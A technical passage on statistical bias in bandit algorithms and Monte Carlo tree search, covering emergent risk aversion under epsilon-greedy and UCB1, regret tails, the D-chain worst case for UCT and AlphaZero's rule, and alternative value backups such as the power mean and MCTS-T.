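The table entries come from these formulas with c = √2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The entries are approximate because the formulas are exact only in the limit of long runs.

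| Arm | Total pulls | Own pulls | Standard error | Bias | Bias relative to standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One of two tied for best | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.0071 | −0.0008 | 12% |
| One of two tied for best | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 0.0007 | −0.00007 | 10% |
| Trailing by 0.4 | 10,000 | 94 | 0.052 | −0.012 | 23% |
| Trailing by 0.4 | 1,000,000 | 168 | 0.039 | −0.007 | 19% |

For tied arms, the standardised bias (the bias divided by the standard error) fades only as 1/√(log T). A hundred times as many pulls cut the standard error to a tenth but barely change the ratio in the last column. This persistent bias can mislead a statistician who analyses the data as if the sample sizes had been fixed. In an example from Wang and colleagues with three tied arms and normally distributed rewards, a test with a nominal error rate of 5% wrongly rejects an arm's true mean as too high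 6.8% of the time after 1,000 pulls, and still does so 6.6% of the time after 10,000.

Wang and colleagues find that the bias for a clearly worse arm is of the order of the standard error squared. The bias is therefore far smaller than the standard error once the arm has been pulled many times, but UCB1 takes a very long time to pull it that often. At the budgets in the table, the bias is still about a fifth of the standard error, a larger share than for the tied arms. Wang and colleagues conclude that the main problem with such an arm is its small sample.

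This average bias hardly matters when one arm is much better than the other, since an error of −0.012 is small next to a gap of 0.4. When two arms are close in value and equally noisy, they have the same bias, so it cancels when the planner compares them. If one arm is noisier, the planner underestimates it more, because the bias grows with the variance, and so tends to favour the steadier arm. Wang and colleagues prove the formula for exact ties and conjecture that it also holds when the gap is well below f/√T (about 0.04 for 10,000 pulls).

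Neglect can still do harm despite these small average errors, because they are means over many searches and a single search can have a much larger error. The averages also depend on the exploration constant, c. For rewards between 0 and 1, the theorem requires c to be above about 0.71, and many programs use much smaller values. In the example with c = 0.2 and a risky move that wins 60% of the time, 40% of searches with 800 simulations end with an estimate of 0 for that move. Even if all the other searches ended with an estimate of exactly 0.6, the average would be 0.36, a bias of −0.24.

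### What it costs to reduce the bias

More exploration reduces the bias but increases regret. Wang and colleagues show that, for every arm except a single best one, the product of the standardised bias and the square root of the regret approaches a limit that does not depend on how fast the exploration term grows. Doubling the exploration constant therefore halves the standardised bias and quadruples the regret.

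Higher cumulative regret is often acceptable in planning, because simple regret matters more there. The theorem also applies, for any positive constant, to the square-root rule that Tolpin and Shimony proposed for the root of the tree, because the rule's exploration term grows much faster than a logarithm. With c = √2 and 10,000 pulls, the bias of a clearly worse arm falls from 23% of its standard error under UCB1 to about 7% under the square-root rule.

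Another approach is to correct the averages afterwards. Nie and colleagues tested a method that takes two samples at every pull, using one to guide the search and keeping the other for the final estimate. The final estimate is unbiased but uses only half of the data. In short runs with two or five arms, its mean squared error was 1% to 35% higher than that of the ordinary averages.

They also developed a statistical estimator that accounts for the selection rule. In the same short runs, it removed at least 82% of the bias and usually reduced the squared error substantially, but it requires adding random noise to the selection rule. Neither correction gives a neglected arm more pulls. If a branch has had one visit in 800 simulations, even an unbiased estimate of its value will be very unreliable.

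### Why a tree is different

All of these theorems assume that an arm's rewards are independent draws from a fixed distribution. In a search tree, a branch's results drift over time. They are also not independent, because successive simulations share parts of the same path, so one mistaken evaluation can affect many of them.

The basic asymmetry remains, because UCT still gives fewer visits to a branch with a low average. But the theorems no longer determine the direction or size of the bias. Suppose a branch starts badly because the search has not yet found the one good continuation. With independent rewards, further visits would only average out bad luck. In the tree, they could also lead the search to that continuation and so raise later rewards, which makes neglecting the branch more harmful.

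## When biased sampling turns into risk aversion

If a planner underestimates the noisier of two equally good options, it should choose the steadier one more often. The size of this effect depends on how much the planner explores, and it is easiest to calculate for a learner that does not explore at all.

Suppose a safe arm always pays 0.5, and a risky arm pays 0 or 1 with equal chance. A greedy learner tries each arm once and then always pulls the one with the higher average, choosing the risky arm if they tie. Let D be the risky arm's wins minus its losses. The learner keeps pulling the risky arm as long as D is at least 0. Each pull moves D up or down by 1 with equal probability, so D follows a symmetric random walk. When D reaches −1, the learner switches to the safe arm permanently, because D can't change without further pulls of the risky arm. With probability one, the walk eventually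 reaches −1 and the learner settles on the safe arm, even though both arms have the same expected reward.

Half of greedy learners switch after a single pull of the risky arm. About 25% still choose it after 10 pulls, 8% after 100 and 0.8% after 10,000.

Switching doesn't lower the average reward when the arms are equally good, but greedy learners also abandon risky arms that are better. If the risky arm wins 60% of the time, the probability that D ever reaches −1 is 0.4/0.6, so two-thirds of greedy learners settle on the worse arm. A greedy learner is as likely to keep the risky arm as to drop it only when that arm wins two-thirds of the time.

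### A little exploration

In each round, the epsilon-greedy algorithm picks an arm at random with probability ε and otherwise picks the arm with the highest average reward. Haupt and Narayanan (2026), in *Algorithmic Risk Aversion and Recommendation-Mediated Demand*, call an algorithm risk-neutral if, in the long run, it chooses arms of equal expected reward equally often. It is risk-averse if it chooses the less risky one more often, and perfectly risk-averse if the probability of choosing the least risky one approaches one. They prove that epsilon-greedy is perfectly risk-averse if ε falls to zero slowly enough that the algorithm never stops exploring, one of the best arms pays a constant amount, and the rewards of the other arms have continuous, symmetric distributions. An earlier version, Haupt and Narayanan's *Risk aversion in learning algorithms and recommendation systems* (2022), proves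 the result for a choice between a sure 0 and a coin flip between +1 and −1, which is the example above on a different scale.

Exploration with a fixed ε of 0.1 does not remove the effect. The learner pulls the risky arm in 95% of rounds when D is positive but in only 5% when D is negative, so D moves much farther from zero when it is positive. Every pull is a fair bet, so D must average zero over many runs, and it must therefore be positive less often than negative. Typical distances from zero grow with the square root of the number of pulls, so the ratio of positive to negative distances is √(0.95/0.05), or about 4.4 to 1. The risky arm is therefore ahead in about 19% of runs. This share falls to 7% with an ε of 0.01 and approaches zero as ε does.

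Haupt and Narayanan's proof uses the time since D last crossed zero, which grows without limit. If D is positive now, it must have stayed positive for that whole time while moving in nearly every round. The probability that a random walk stays positive for n moves shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so a positive D becomes increasingly unlikely. A negative D moves much less often, so it can easily stay negative for just as long.

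In simulations, Haupt and Narayanan found a weaker form of the same tendency when no arm was constant. The tendency also persists for some time when the risky arm has the higher expected reward. In one such case, epsilon-greedy still chose the safe arm more than half the time after 1,000 rounds. In the 2022 simulations, where rewards were +1 or −1 and the risky arm was better by 0.2, the effect lasted for almost all of the 500 rounds. The peer-reviewed version, Haupt and Narayanan's *Risk preferences of learning algorithms* (2024), also describes the effect as transient when the risky arm is better.

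The 2022 paper also tested a recommendation system that used a neural network to predict the ratings of 1,000 users. Genres with noisier ratings had the same expected rating as the others, but the system recommended them over 10% less often than it would have under an even split. The effect can therefore appear in learners that don't keep a separate average for each option.

### Two ways to restore neutrality

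Haupt and Narayanan's first correction, reweighting, divides each reward by the square root of the probability with which the learner chose that arm. With an ε of 0.1, a reward from the risky arm is multiplied by about 4.5 if the learner had a 5% chance of choosing it, and by about 1 if the chance was 95%. When D is below zero, it then moves less often but in larger steps, and these two effects cancel. The proof covers two arms with an average reward of zero, one of them constant, and requires the exploration rate to fall more slowly than 1/√t. In simulations, the correction failed when the exploration rate fell as 1/t or when there was a third, worse arm.

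Dividing by the full probability would give unbiased estimates of the rewards, but in simulations it made the learner risk-seeking. The calculation above gives the same result because the steps below zero are now too large. With an ε of 0.1, the risky arm would be ahead in 81% of runs instead of 19%. Unbiased estimates are therefore not enough to make a learner's choices risk-neutral. Reweighting also cannot be applied directly to UCT, which always picks the branch with the highest score and so has no choice probabilities between 0 and 1 to divide by.

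The second correction adds a UCB1-style exploration bonus to each average. Haupt and Narayanan prove that this makes epsilon-greedy risk-neutral for any number of equally good arms if the exploration constant exceeds a threshold, which they specify only as greater than 1. The corrected algorithm is UCB1 with additional random exploration that vanishes over time. Since UCT applies UCB1 at every node, this result is the main objection to calling UCT risk-averse.

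The proof builds on *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms* (Kalvit and Zeevi, 2021), which proved that UCB1 divides its pulls evenly between two equally good arms in the long run. In 20,000 simulated runs of 10,000 pulls with two identical arms, each arm's share under UCB1 clustered around one half. Thompson sampling draws a possible value for each arm from a probability distribution based on the rewards so far, then pulls the arm with the highest draw. Under this method, an arm's share ranged from almost none of the pulls to almost all of them.

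The shares even out because the bonus eventually becomes large relative to the chance error in the risky arm's average. After T pulls split evenly between the arms, that error is typically about σ/√(T/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the risky arm's rewards, and the bonus is c√(ln T)/√(T/2). The ratio of the bonus to the error is therefore c√(ln T)/σ, which grows very slowly with T.

### The objection at finite budgets

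The same reasoning shows how far UCB1 is from neutral after T pulls. Suppose the risky arm has received a share (1 + δ)/2 of the pulls, where δ is small. Because UCB1 keeps the scores equal, the arm's average must be above 0.5 by an amount roughly proportional to δ. Its total winnings above 0.5 per pull are then proportional to δ(1 + δ). These winnings must average zero over many runs, since every pull is a fair bet, so the average of δ is minus the average of δ². Working out the typical size of δ gives

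$$\text{expected share of the risky arm} \approx \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\sigma^2}{2c^2 \ln T}.$$

With the theoretical constant c = √2, the risky arm gets on average 49.3% of the first 10,000 pulls and 49.5% of the first million. A planner using this constant is thus slightly risk-averse, but the effect is too small to matter much.

In the 2022 version of Haupt and Narayanan's simulations, UCB also chose the risky arm slightly less than half the time. Averaged over 5,000 runs of 5,000 rounds, the probability of choosing it levelled off at about 46.5%. The formula gives about 48% for their bonus and rewards, so it gets the direction right but understates the effect. They concluded that UCB was risk-averse, though much less so than epsilon-greedy. Their later workshop abstract, *Risk Aversion of Online Learning Algorithms*, states instead that UCB avoids the problem "by debiasing their estimates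 of arm rewards". That explanation cannot be right, because Nie and colleagues showed that UCB1's averages are still biased. UCB1 becomes risk-neutral because the bonus brings the learner back to an arm with a low average.

With a small exploration constant such as c = 0.2, it would take about 10²⁰⁰ pulls for luck to become as small relative to the bonus as it is after 10,000 pulls with c = √2. The formula above does not apply at realistic budgets, because the shares are too uneven, but the waiting times calculated earlier give a lower bound on how often the planner picks the safe arm. In half of all searches with 800 simulations, the risky arm loses its first trial and is never tried again. In another one in 16, it wins once, then loses three times, and is not tried again within the 800 simulations. The planner therefore picks the safe arm in at least 56% of searches.

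In 2026, Haupt and Narayanan also tested a high and a low constant, using random rewards between −1 and +1. They report risk neutrality with a constant of 2 and risk aversion with 0.02. The evidence for neutrality is somewhat unclear. According to one plot's caption, the safer arm was chosen most of the time, which contradicts the text.

The objection therefore holds for UCB1 with the theoretical constant but not with the small constants that many programs use. There is little direct evidence for UCT. The 2022 paper argues in an appendix that UCT undersamples part of the tree after a low reward and that this suggests risk-averse behaviour, but it does not test the claim.

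### Optimal learners and skewed rewards

Psychologists and organisation theorists had reached similar conclusions about people. James March showed in *Learning to Be Risk Averse* (1996) that simulated learners with no built-in attitude to risk could learn to behave as if they were risk-averse or risk-seeking. Denrell proved in *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007) that even a learner following an optimal policy can come to prefer a sure thing to a risky option with the same expected value and a symmetric distribution.

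For example, a learner has ten pulls to divide between an arm that always pays 0.5 and a risky arm whose probability of winning is unknown. The learner considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. The best policy, found by working backwards from the last pull, is to leave the risky arm the first time its losses outnumber its wins, as the greedy learner does. If the risky arm really wins half the time, 75% of learners following this policy choose the sure payment on their tenth pull.

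The policy is optimal because the unknown arm might be much better than 0.5, and a learner who starts with a few wins can benefit if it is. If the arm is worth exactly 0.5, leaving it loses no expected reward. The policy depends on the learner's initial beliefs. An optimal learner who already knew that the arms were equally good would be indifferent between them, as noted in the 2022 paper.

Denrell also showed that learners can become risk-seeking when the risky option's rewards are negatively skewed, that is, usually a little above average but occasionally far below it. The table compares three risky arms, each with an average reward of 0.5, against a safe arm that always gives 0.5. It lists the share of greedy learners still choosing the risky arm after a given number of pulls.

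| Risky arm | After 1 pull | After 20 pulls | After 100 pulls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pays 0 or 1 with equal chance | 50% | 18% | 8% |
| Usually pays 0.51, but 0 once in 51 pulls | 98% | 67% | 28% |
| Usually pays 0.49, but 1 once in 51 pulls | 2% | 2% | 1% |

The last two arms have the same mean and variance, so the difference between them comes entirely from skew. The 0.51 arm looks slightly better than the safe one until its first zero. The 0.49 arm nearly always looks worse from the start, and a greedy learner drops it before seeing its occasional large reward. In the long run, greedy learners leave all three arms, but a majority stay with the 0.51 arm for about 35 pulls. *Hot Stove Effect*, a summary of the psychological research, cites experiments in which people also took fewer risks as they gained experience, because the chance of having had a bad result grows over time.

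Sampling both arms equally does not remove the effect of skew. A planner that gave each arm 20 simulations would get no zeros from the 0.51 arm 67% of the time, and would then recommend it over the safe arm. For the coin-flip arm, equal sampling would remove the risk aversion, which arises because the planner stops sampling the arm after bad results. Haupt and Narayanan tested one asymmetric arm, with exponentially distributed rewards, against a safe arm, and epsilon-greedy chose the safe arm most of the time. But exponential rewards have positive skew, so the test could not reveal the risk-seeking that Denrell described.

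### Very bad runs

A learner that avoids risky arms can still vary greatly in its own performance from run to run. Fan and Glynn showed that an algorithm tuned for the lowest expected regret occasionally has a disastrous run, usually because the best arm gave low rewards early on. Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári had discussed the same scenario informally in 2009 and bounded the probability of such runs for a version of UCB. Their upper bound fell only as a power of the number of pulls. Fan and Glynn proved a matching lower bound, which showed that disastrous runs are as common as the upper bound allows.

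They also found that disasters are nearly as frequent as the expected regret allows. If expected regret over T pulls is of order log T, the probability of regret proportional to T can be at most of order (log T)/T, because more frequent disasters would be enough to push the expectation higher. Algorithms tuned for expected regret come close to this limit, so their expected squared regret grows at least roughly in proportion to T, even though their expected regret grows only logarithmically. Fan and Glynn show that expected regret also gets worse when an arm's successive rewards are more strongly correlated than the algorithm assumes, as they can be in a tree search.

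These disasters are so common because the time before the search returns to an unlucky arm grows exponentially with the arm's number of visits. The run of bad results needed to keep the search away from it for T pulls therefore grows only in proportion to log T, and the probability of such a run shrinks only as a power of T.

Suppose a safe arm is worth 0.5, a risky arm wins 60% of the time, and c = 0.2. If the risky arm loses its first two pulls, which has a probability of 16%, UCB1 won't try it again within 10,000 pulls, even though it is the better arm. For UCB1 to neglect it for a million pulls takes three initial losses, which have a probability of 6.4%. Under Tolpin and Shimony's square-root rule with the same constant, it would take 15 straight losses for the arm to be neglected for 10,000 pulls, which has a probability of about one in a million, and more than 150 for a million pulls.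 UCB1 with c = √2 is also unlikely to neglect the arm in this example, since it would take 63 straight losses to do so for 10,000 pulls.

Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2023), in *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits*, found the best possible trade-off between expected regret and the risk of very large regret. They had already shown that an algorithm whose regret grows only logarithmically in every problem cannot make large regret exponentially unlikely. The 2023 paper allows expected regret in any given problem to grow as T to the power β, for a chosen β between 0 and 1. If T is known in advance, the probability of a much larger regret can fall about as fast as exp(−T^β), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If T is not known, the best possible rate for a regret of x is about exp(−x^β), which is slower because x is smaller than T. With β = ½, T = 10,000 and x = 1,000, the exponents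 are about −100 and −32.

Simchi-Levi and colleagues designed algorithms that achieve these rates by changing the exploration bonus. When a planner runs a fixed number of simulations, T is known in advance, so the planner could in principle use the better version. But like the theorems on bias, these results assume independent rewards and do not carry over directly to a search tree.

### A preference or a side effect

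Some algorithms are risk-averse by design. *Risk-Aversion in Multi-armed Bandits* (Sani, Lazaric and Munos, 2012), for example, proposes algorithms that rank arms by a combination of mean and variance chosen by the designer. With enough weight on variance, such an algorithm gives up expected reward for a steadier arm, and more data only helps it identify that arm more reliably. In epsilon-greedy and UCB1, the apparent risk aversion comes from incomplete information about the arms. It disappears with enough data if the risky arm is better, and it can turn into risk-seeking if the rewards are negatively skewed.

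A side effect of this kind need not even be a consistent preference. The 2022 paper argues that epsilon-greedy's choices can be circular, and it is easy to construct a case for a greedy learner. Take three arms, each worth 0.5 on average:

- Arm A pays 0.7 with probability 60% and 0.2 otherwise.
- Arm B always pays 0.5.
- Arm C pays 0.8 with probability 40% and 0.3 otherwise.

A learner that compares two arms after one trial of each picks A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% of the time, and C over A 64% of the time. No fixed attitude to risk produces this pattern, because someone who ranked the arms by mean and variance, or by any other measure of their value, could not prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

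The effect of more exploration depends on why a planner avoids a risky move. If a UCT program avoids the move because of an early loss, a larger exploration constant can make it search the move again. If it avoids the move because its designer included a penalty for variance, more exploration will improve its estimate of the variance, and it may avoid the move even more consistently.

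## Averaging values up the tree, and delays that grow with depth

The average reward of a bandit arm estimates the arm's value. A branch of a search tree is different because it contains further decisions, many of which the planner will make itself. The branch is worth as much as its best line, but UCT records the average of all the lines it has tried there, including bad ones that the planner would never play. Kocsis and Szepesvári expected this error to fade, since UCT gradually concentrates on the best follow-up and the average then approaches the best value. But that only happens if UCT keeps visiting the branch, and it visits a branch less often when the average is low.

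### One good follow-up among ten

Suppose move A always leads to a reward of 0.4. After move B, the planner can choose among ten follow-ups, one worth 1 and nine worth 0. The outcome of each move is certain, so B is worth 1 to a planner that knows which follow-up to choose. Each visit to B tries one follow-up, and, as in standard UCT, the search tries all ten in random order before repeating any.

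If the first n follow-ups return 0, B trails A by 0.4. With c = 0.2, the waiting-time formula for an unlucky branch then implies that the search next visits B at about simulation exp(n × 0.4²/0.2²), or e⁴ⁿ. The table also includes A's own exploration bonus, which somewhat lengthens the shorter waits.

| Visit to B | Simulation, if all earlier visits returned 0 | Chance of having found the good follow-up |
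| --- | --- | --- |
| 2nd | 126th | 20% |
| 3rd | about 4,300th | 30% |
| 4th | about 180,000th | 40% |
| 5th | about 9 million | 50% |
| 10th | about 4 × 10¹⁵ | 100% |

Whether the search finds the good follow-up therefore depends on the order in which it tries them. A search of 10,000 simulations misses it 70% of the time. A search that split its visits evenly between A and B would find it within 20 simulations, and UCT with c = √2 would find it within 40.

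The search can find the good follow-up and still play A. Suppose it tries that follow-up first, so that B's average is 1. The next visits go to untried follow-ups, which return 0 and pull the average down to 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4. From the third visit on, B's average is below A's, and the waits between visits to B begin again. After 10,000 simulations, B has seven visits and an average of 1/7, so the search plays A. It would need about six billion simulations to try all ten follow-ups and start repeating the good one. Some programs give untried moves a finite score, which lets the search repeat a good follow-up at once. In those programs, finding the good follow-up is usually enough for the search to play B.

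UCT values B like a gamble with a one-in-ten chance of winning, because averaging treats the planner's own future choices as if they were random. B carries no risk for a planner that has found the right follow-up, even though rejecting it looks cautious. Averaging therefore works against any move that needs one precise continuation. When the opponent chooses the follow-up, averaging makes a dangerous move look safer.

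### The D-chain

Coquelin and Munos (2007) showed in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* how much worse this becomes when the best reward is several moves deep. In their example, now known as the D-chain, the planner faces a sequence of D decisions, and at each one it can leave the chain for a fixed reward or continue. The exits give rewards of (D−1)/D, (D−2)/D and so on down to 0, and continuing at the last decision gives 1. With D = 20, the first exit gives 0.95 and the second 0.90. The search tries the exit first at each new node.

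Until the search reaches the end of the chain, every result from continuing is worse than the exit it passed up, so further visits make the correct first move look like the wrong one.

UCT can take impractically long even with three decisions, where the exits pay 2/3, 1/3 and 0. It finds the reward of 1 on simulation 12 with c = √2, on about simulation 2,600 with c = 0.4, and only after about 10⁵⁹ simulations with c = 0.2. UCT has to visit the third node twice to find this reward, because the first visit tries the exit worth 0. With c = 0.2, it does not return to the third node until its 48th visit to the second node. By then the second node's average is about 0.33, compared with 0.67 for the exit at the root, so the 48th visit does not happen until about simulation e¹³⁶, or 10⁵⁹.

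For a longer chain, let N be the number of visits to one node on the chain and n the number to the next node down. Before the search finds the final reward, the average from continuing is lower than the exit's by at least 1/D. UCT continues only if the exploration bonus makes up the difference:

$$c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}} \ge \frac{1}{D} \quad\text{and so}\quad N \ge \exp\!\left(\frac{n}{c^2D^2}\right).$$

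Each node thus needs exponentially many visits in the number needed by the next node down, and the root is D levels above the end. Coquelin and Munos conclude that the total number of visits grows like a tower of exponentials whose height is proportional to D.

They also tried a bonus of √(√N/n), the same form that Tolpin and Shimony later used at the root. It gives N ≥ n²/D⁴, so each level squares the count instead of exponentiating it.

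The same argument works for AlphaZero's rule, PUCT, whose bonus for a move is cP√N/(1+n), where P is the prior and n counts the earlier visits. If n now includes the visit about to happen, the bonus is cP√N/n. It has to be at least 1/D, and P is at most 1, so

$$N \ge \left(\frac{n}{cD}\right)^2.$$

This again involves squaring at every level. A smaller prior P on the correct move makes the requirement stricter, because P multiplies cD in the denominator.

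### Correcting the numbers

For the square-root bonus and D = 20, Coquelin and Munos give a minimum of 10¹⁵⁶⁸³⁷ simulations, but their algebra does not support this figure. When they chain the inequalities together, the powers of D⁴ should accumulate as 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 and so on, but they wrote 1 + 2 + 3. With the correct exponents the bound is useless, because it starts from two visits near the end of the chain, and 2²/20⁴ is far below 1. Squaring the number of visits and dividing by D⁴ gives a larger number only when a node has more than D⁴ = 160,000 visits.

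A simpler argument covers the earlier levels. Since the exit has the higher average, the search continues only when continuing has had fewer visits than the exit. Each node therefore needs at least twice as many visits as the next one down. The counts grow by doubling until squaring, or exponentiation for UCT, gives a larger bound. The table gives the resulting lower bounds. The AlphaZero row assumes the network gives both moves the same prior.

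| Rule | Growth per level after the doubling stage | 20 decisions | 30 decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UCT, c = √2 | Exponential | a number with over 800 billion digits | larger still |
| Square-root bonus | Squaring | about 1.7 million | over 10²¹⁷ |
| AlphaZero's rule, c = 2 | Squaring | over 10⁷⁷ | over 10³⁹⁰⁰⁰ |

In the AlphaZero row with 20 decisions, for example, (cD)² is 1,600. The count doubles to 4,096 over 12 levels, more than twice 1,600. Each of the remaining eight levels squares the ratio of the count to 1,600, so the ratio ends above 2 to the power 2⁸, or 2²⁵⁶. In general, the last two rules need a number of visits that is doubly exponential in D, once D is large enough for squaring to begin. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2024) likewise reports double-exponential time on the D-chain for AlphaGo and its descendants.

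The problem itself does not require the long delay. Breadth-first search, which examines every position at one depth before going deeper, needs about 2ᴰ steps, or about a million for D = 20. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* proposes a method that treats nodes already visited as new starting points and divides its effort among them according to weights. When the weights are the observed rewards, the method takes only about the square root of breadth-first time, up to a logarithmic factor, even though the rewards on the chain are still misleading.

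### How far the worst case applies

The D-chain is an adversarial construction in which every step along the best line looks worse than the last until the final move. In many real problems, though, a branch with one good line has other decent lines nearby. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020) note in *The Second Type of Uncertainty in Monte Carlo Tree Search* that tree search in general relies on this kind of correlation between outcomes in the same subtree. They argue that without it, there is little alternative to searching everything.

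The loss in the original chain is also small despite the long delay. With D = 20, a planner that takes the first exit gets 0.95 instead of 1. But halving all the exits' rewards raises the loss to more than half of the best reward, and AlphaZero's rule with c = 2 would still need more than 10²² simulations.

The bounds also depend on the search returning to lines it has already finished. The chain is deterministic, so a second visit to an exit that ends the game provides no information. A program that marked finished lines and never repeated them would find the reward within 21 simulations. This shortcut is less useful if an exit leads to a large subtree in which every ending gives the same reward, as in Coquelin and Munos's version, because the program might then have to go through about a million endings. It does not work at all if the rewards are random, because repeating a line then provides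 information.

Because the chain is deterministic, its delays are not due to chance. If the search tries exits first, it makes the same mistake on every run, so repeating it with new random numbers would not reveal the problem.

### The gap in the 2006 proof

The chain is consistent with Kocsis and Szepesvári's claim that UCT eventually finds the best move. Coquelin and Munos accept that claim and treat the delay as a long initial phase, after which regret grows only logarithmically. The dispute over the 2006 proof concerns a different step.

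UCB1's logarithmic bonus assumes independent rewards, but in a tree a node's rewards come from another bandit algorithm further down. The original proof required that lower algorithm's total reward to stay close to its expected value with exponentially high probability. Shah and colleagues traced this step to a lemma that assumes a form of conditional independence that rewards in a tree lack.

They doubt that anyone can repair the step as stated. The probability of a disastrous run under UCB falls only polynomially even when rewards are independent, and Salomon and Audibert proved in 2011 that no strategy can do better in general without knowing the number of pulls in advance. The bad early runs that occasionally make a bandit algorithm fail therefore also make it harder to prove that UCT converges at the claimed rate.

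Shah and colleagues replaced the logarithmic bonus with a polynomial one, proportional to N^(1/4)/√n. They proved that, for a fixed-depth search with deterministic moves, the error in the root's expected value shrinks in proportion to 1/√t after t simulations, apart from any error in the evaluation function. *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions* (Cömer, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) extended the underlying bandit bounds to actions with random outcomes.

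This bonus has the same form as Coquelin and Munos's square-root bonus, since √(√N/n) equals N^(1/4)/√n. With an ordinary constant in front, it therefore has the same double-exponential delay on the chain. The theorem is still true because it requires much larger constants. If b is the constant at one level, the proof makes the constant at the level above at least

$$\frac{8RK b^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where K is the number of moves, R the largest possible reward and Δ the gap between the two best moves. This too is a squaring at every level. With two moves, rewards between 0 and 1 and no discounting of later rewards, the constant is at least 16 one level above the lowest decisions, 4,096 two levels above and about 268 million three levels above.

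With a constant of 4,096, a node divides its first billion visits almost equally between two moves, even if one always gives a reward of 1 and the other 0. With constants this large, the search would sample almost uniformly, so it would find the end of a 20-step chain after roughly a million simulations. The polynomial bonus therefore solves the chain problem only with constants that remove the selectivity that makes UCT useful.

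Coquelin and Munos's own remedies involve a similar trade-off. One multiplies the bonus by a factor that grows exponentially with the remaining depth, about 32 million for the moves at the root when D = 20. This makes a node's score very likely to be at least its true value, but the search samples evenly for a very long time, even when one branch contains only zeros and the other only ones. Another, flat UCB, treats every final outcome as a separate arm and gives each node the highest score among the outcomes below it. Its regret eventually stops growing, but the bound on it is still proportional to 2ᴰ.

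Coquelin and Munos's third algorithm, as described in a version of their paper posted in 2014, uses prior knowledge that the outcomes in a branch are similar. A node's score is the lower of two numbers. The first is the highest score among its children. The second is the node's own average plus a statistical margin and an allowance for how much the best outcome below it could exceed the others. If the allowance is small, a few visits can rule out a branch. On the D-chain, a correct allowance must be large because the end of the chain gives a reward of 1 and the line just before it gives 0.

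### Backing up the best value instead of the average

An alternative to averaging is to give each node the value of its best follow-up. In the example with ten follow-ups, B's value would become 1 as soon as the search found the good one, and later zeros would not lower it. But the search would not find it any sooner, because a branch that has returned only zeros has a value of 0 under either method. With c = 0.2 and 10,000 simulations, the search would still miss it 70% of the time.

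Backing up the maximum value instead of the average does not shorten the delay on the D-chain either. The lower bounds use only the fact that every result found by continuing is at least 1/D worse than the exit. This holds for the best result as well as the average, so shortening the delay requires changing which moves the search visits.

*Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration* changes both. Its simplest algorithm, Boltzmann Tree Search (BTS), backs up the maximum and picks each move with a probability proportional to exp(value/temperature), mixed with a little uniform sampling. On a ten-decision chain where the paper reports that UCT settles for the exit worth 0.9, neighbouring options differ by only 0.1. At a temperature of 1, BTS with the chain already in its tree would continue at each node almost half the time and reach the end at least about once in 1,600 trials. At a temperature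 of 0.01, the exit would be about 22,000 times as likely as continuing, ignoring the uniform sampling. The paper proves that the simple regret of BTS falls exponentially with the number of trials at any temperature, but it does not specify the constants.

An older method called MENTS also finds the end of the ten-step chain quickly, by adding a reward for randomness, or entropy, to the value of each node. But this entropy reward can make it converge on the wrong move. When the final reward is 0.5 instead of 1, the best choice is the first exit, worth 0.9. At a temperature of 1, MENTS converges on continuing instead, which it values at about 2.74 because the chain offers many ways to vary later choices.

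Maximum backups create a new error when evaluations are noisy. Suppose a move has ten follow-ups, each worth exactly 0.4, and each evaluation has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The ten evaluations average 0.4 in expectation, but the highest is about 0.55. With ten more choices after each follow-up, the highest of the hundred evaluations is about 0.65. Repeated independent evaluations reduce this upward bias, but a fixed network cannot provide them. The bias favours noisy branches and branches with many options, so a planner with maximum backups can take gambles where UCT would be too cautious.

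Dam (2025), in *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search*, uses a compromise between the two. If the search has visited follow-up a in nₐ of the node's N visits and its estimated value is Qₐ, the power mean is

$$V = \left(\sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\,Q_a^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

Setting p = 1 gives the average, and as p grows the result approaches the maximum. When the search has tried each of B's ten follow-ups once, B's value is 0.1 with p = 1, 0.32 with p = 2 and 0.56 with p = 4, so B ranks above A for any p above about 2.5. In the noisy example, p = 4 gives about 0.43, a much smaller overestimate than the 0.55 from taking the maximum.

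Dam combines this backup with a polynomial bonus for problems with continuous actions and random outcomes. He proves that the error shrinks at a polynomial rate slower than 1/√t and reports better results than three earlier methods on simulated robotic tasks. The power mean cannot give a branch a high value until the search finds a good outcome in it, because all the values it averages are still low.

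### Subtrees with nothing left to find

Moerland and colleagues approached the problem by considering the size of the subtree below each move. One visit reveals everything about a move that ends the game but very little about a move with a million continuations, yet UCT gives both the same exploration bonus if their visit counts are equal.

Their example is also a chain, but every exit pays 0 and only the end pays 1. Unlike in the D-chain, no reward makes exiting look better than continuing. Standard search still fails because it splits its visits about evenly at each node, so only about one simulation in 2ᴺ reaches the end of a chain of length N. For a chain of 25 steps, that is about one in 34 million, even though there are only 26 possible paths.

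The MCTS-T algorithm gives each node a number σ between 0 and 1 for the share of its subtree that remains unexplored. A new node that ends the game gets 0, any other new node gets 1, and a parent gets the average of its children's values, weighted by visits. It multiplies each move's exploration bonus by the σ of the node the move leads to, so a move gets no bonus once the search has exhausted its continuations.

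Extra visits to a large but poor subtree would lower the average of the node above it, making that node look worse than it is. To avoid this, MCTS-T also counts how often the ordinary rule would have chosen each move, and weights the average by those counts.

Moerland and colleagues tested chains of 10, 25, 50 and 100 steps, averaging over 25 episodes. Standard search and MCTS-T both made progress on the shortest chain, with MCTS-T more efficient. On the three longer chains, standard search learned nothing even at the higher budgets, while MCTS-T learned consistently. A version of MCTS-T that also recognises repeated positions had similar success on chains where a wrong move leads back to the start. On the control task CartPole, the grid world FrozenLake and the Atari games Pong and AirRaid, the new algorithms did at least as well as standard search, and their advantage seemed larger at small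 budgets.

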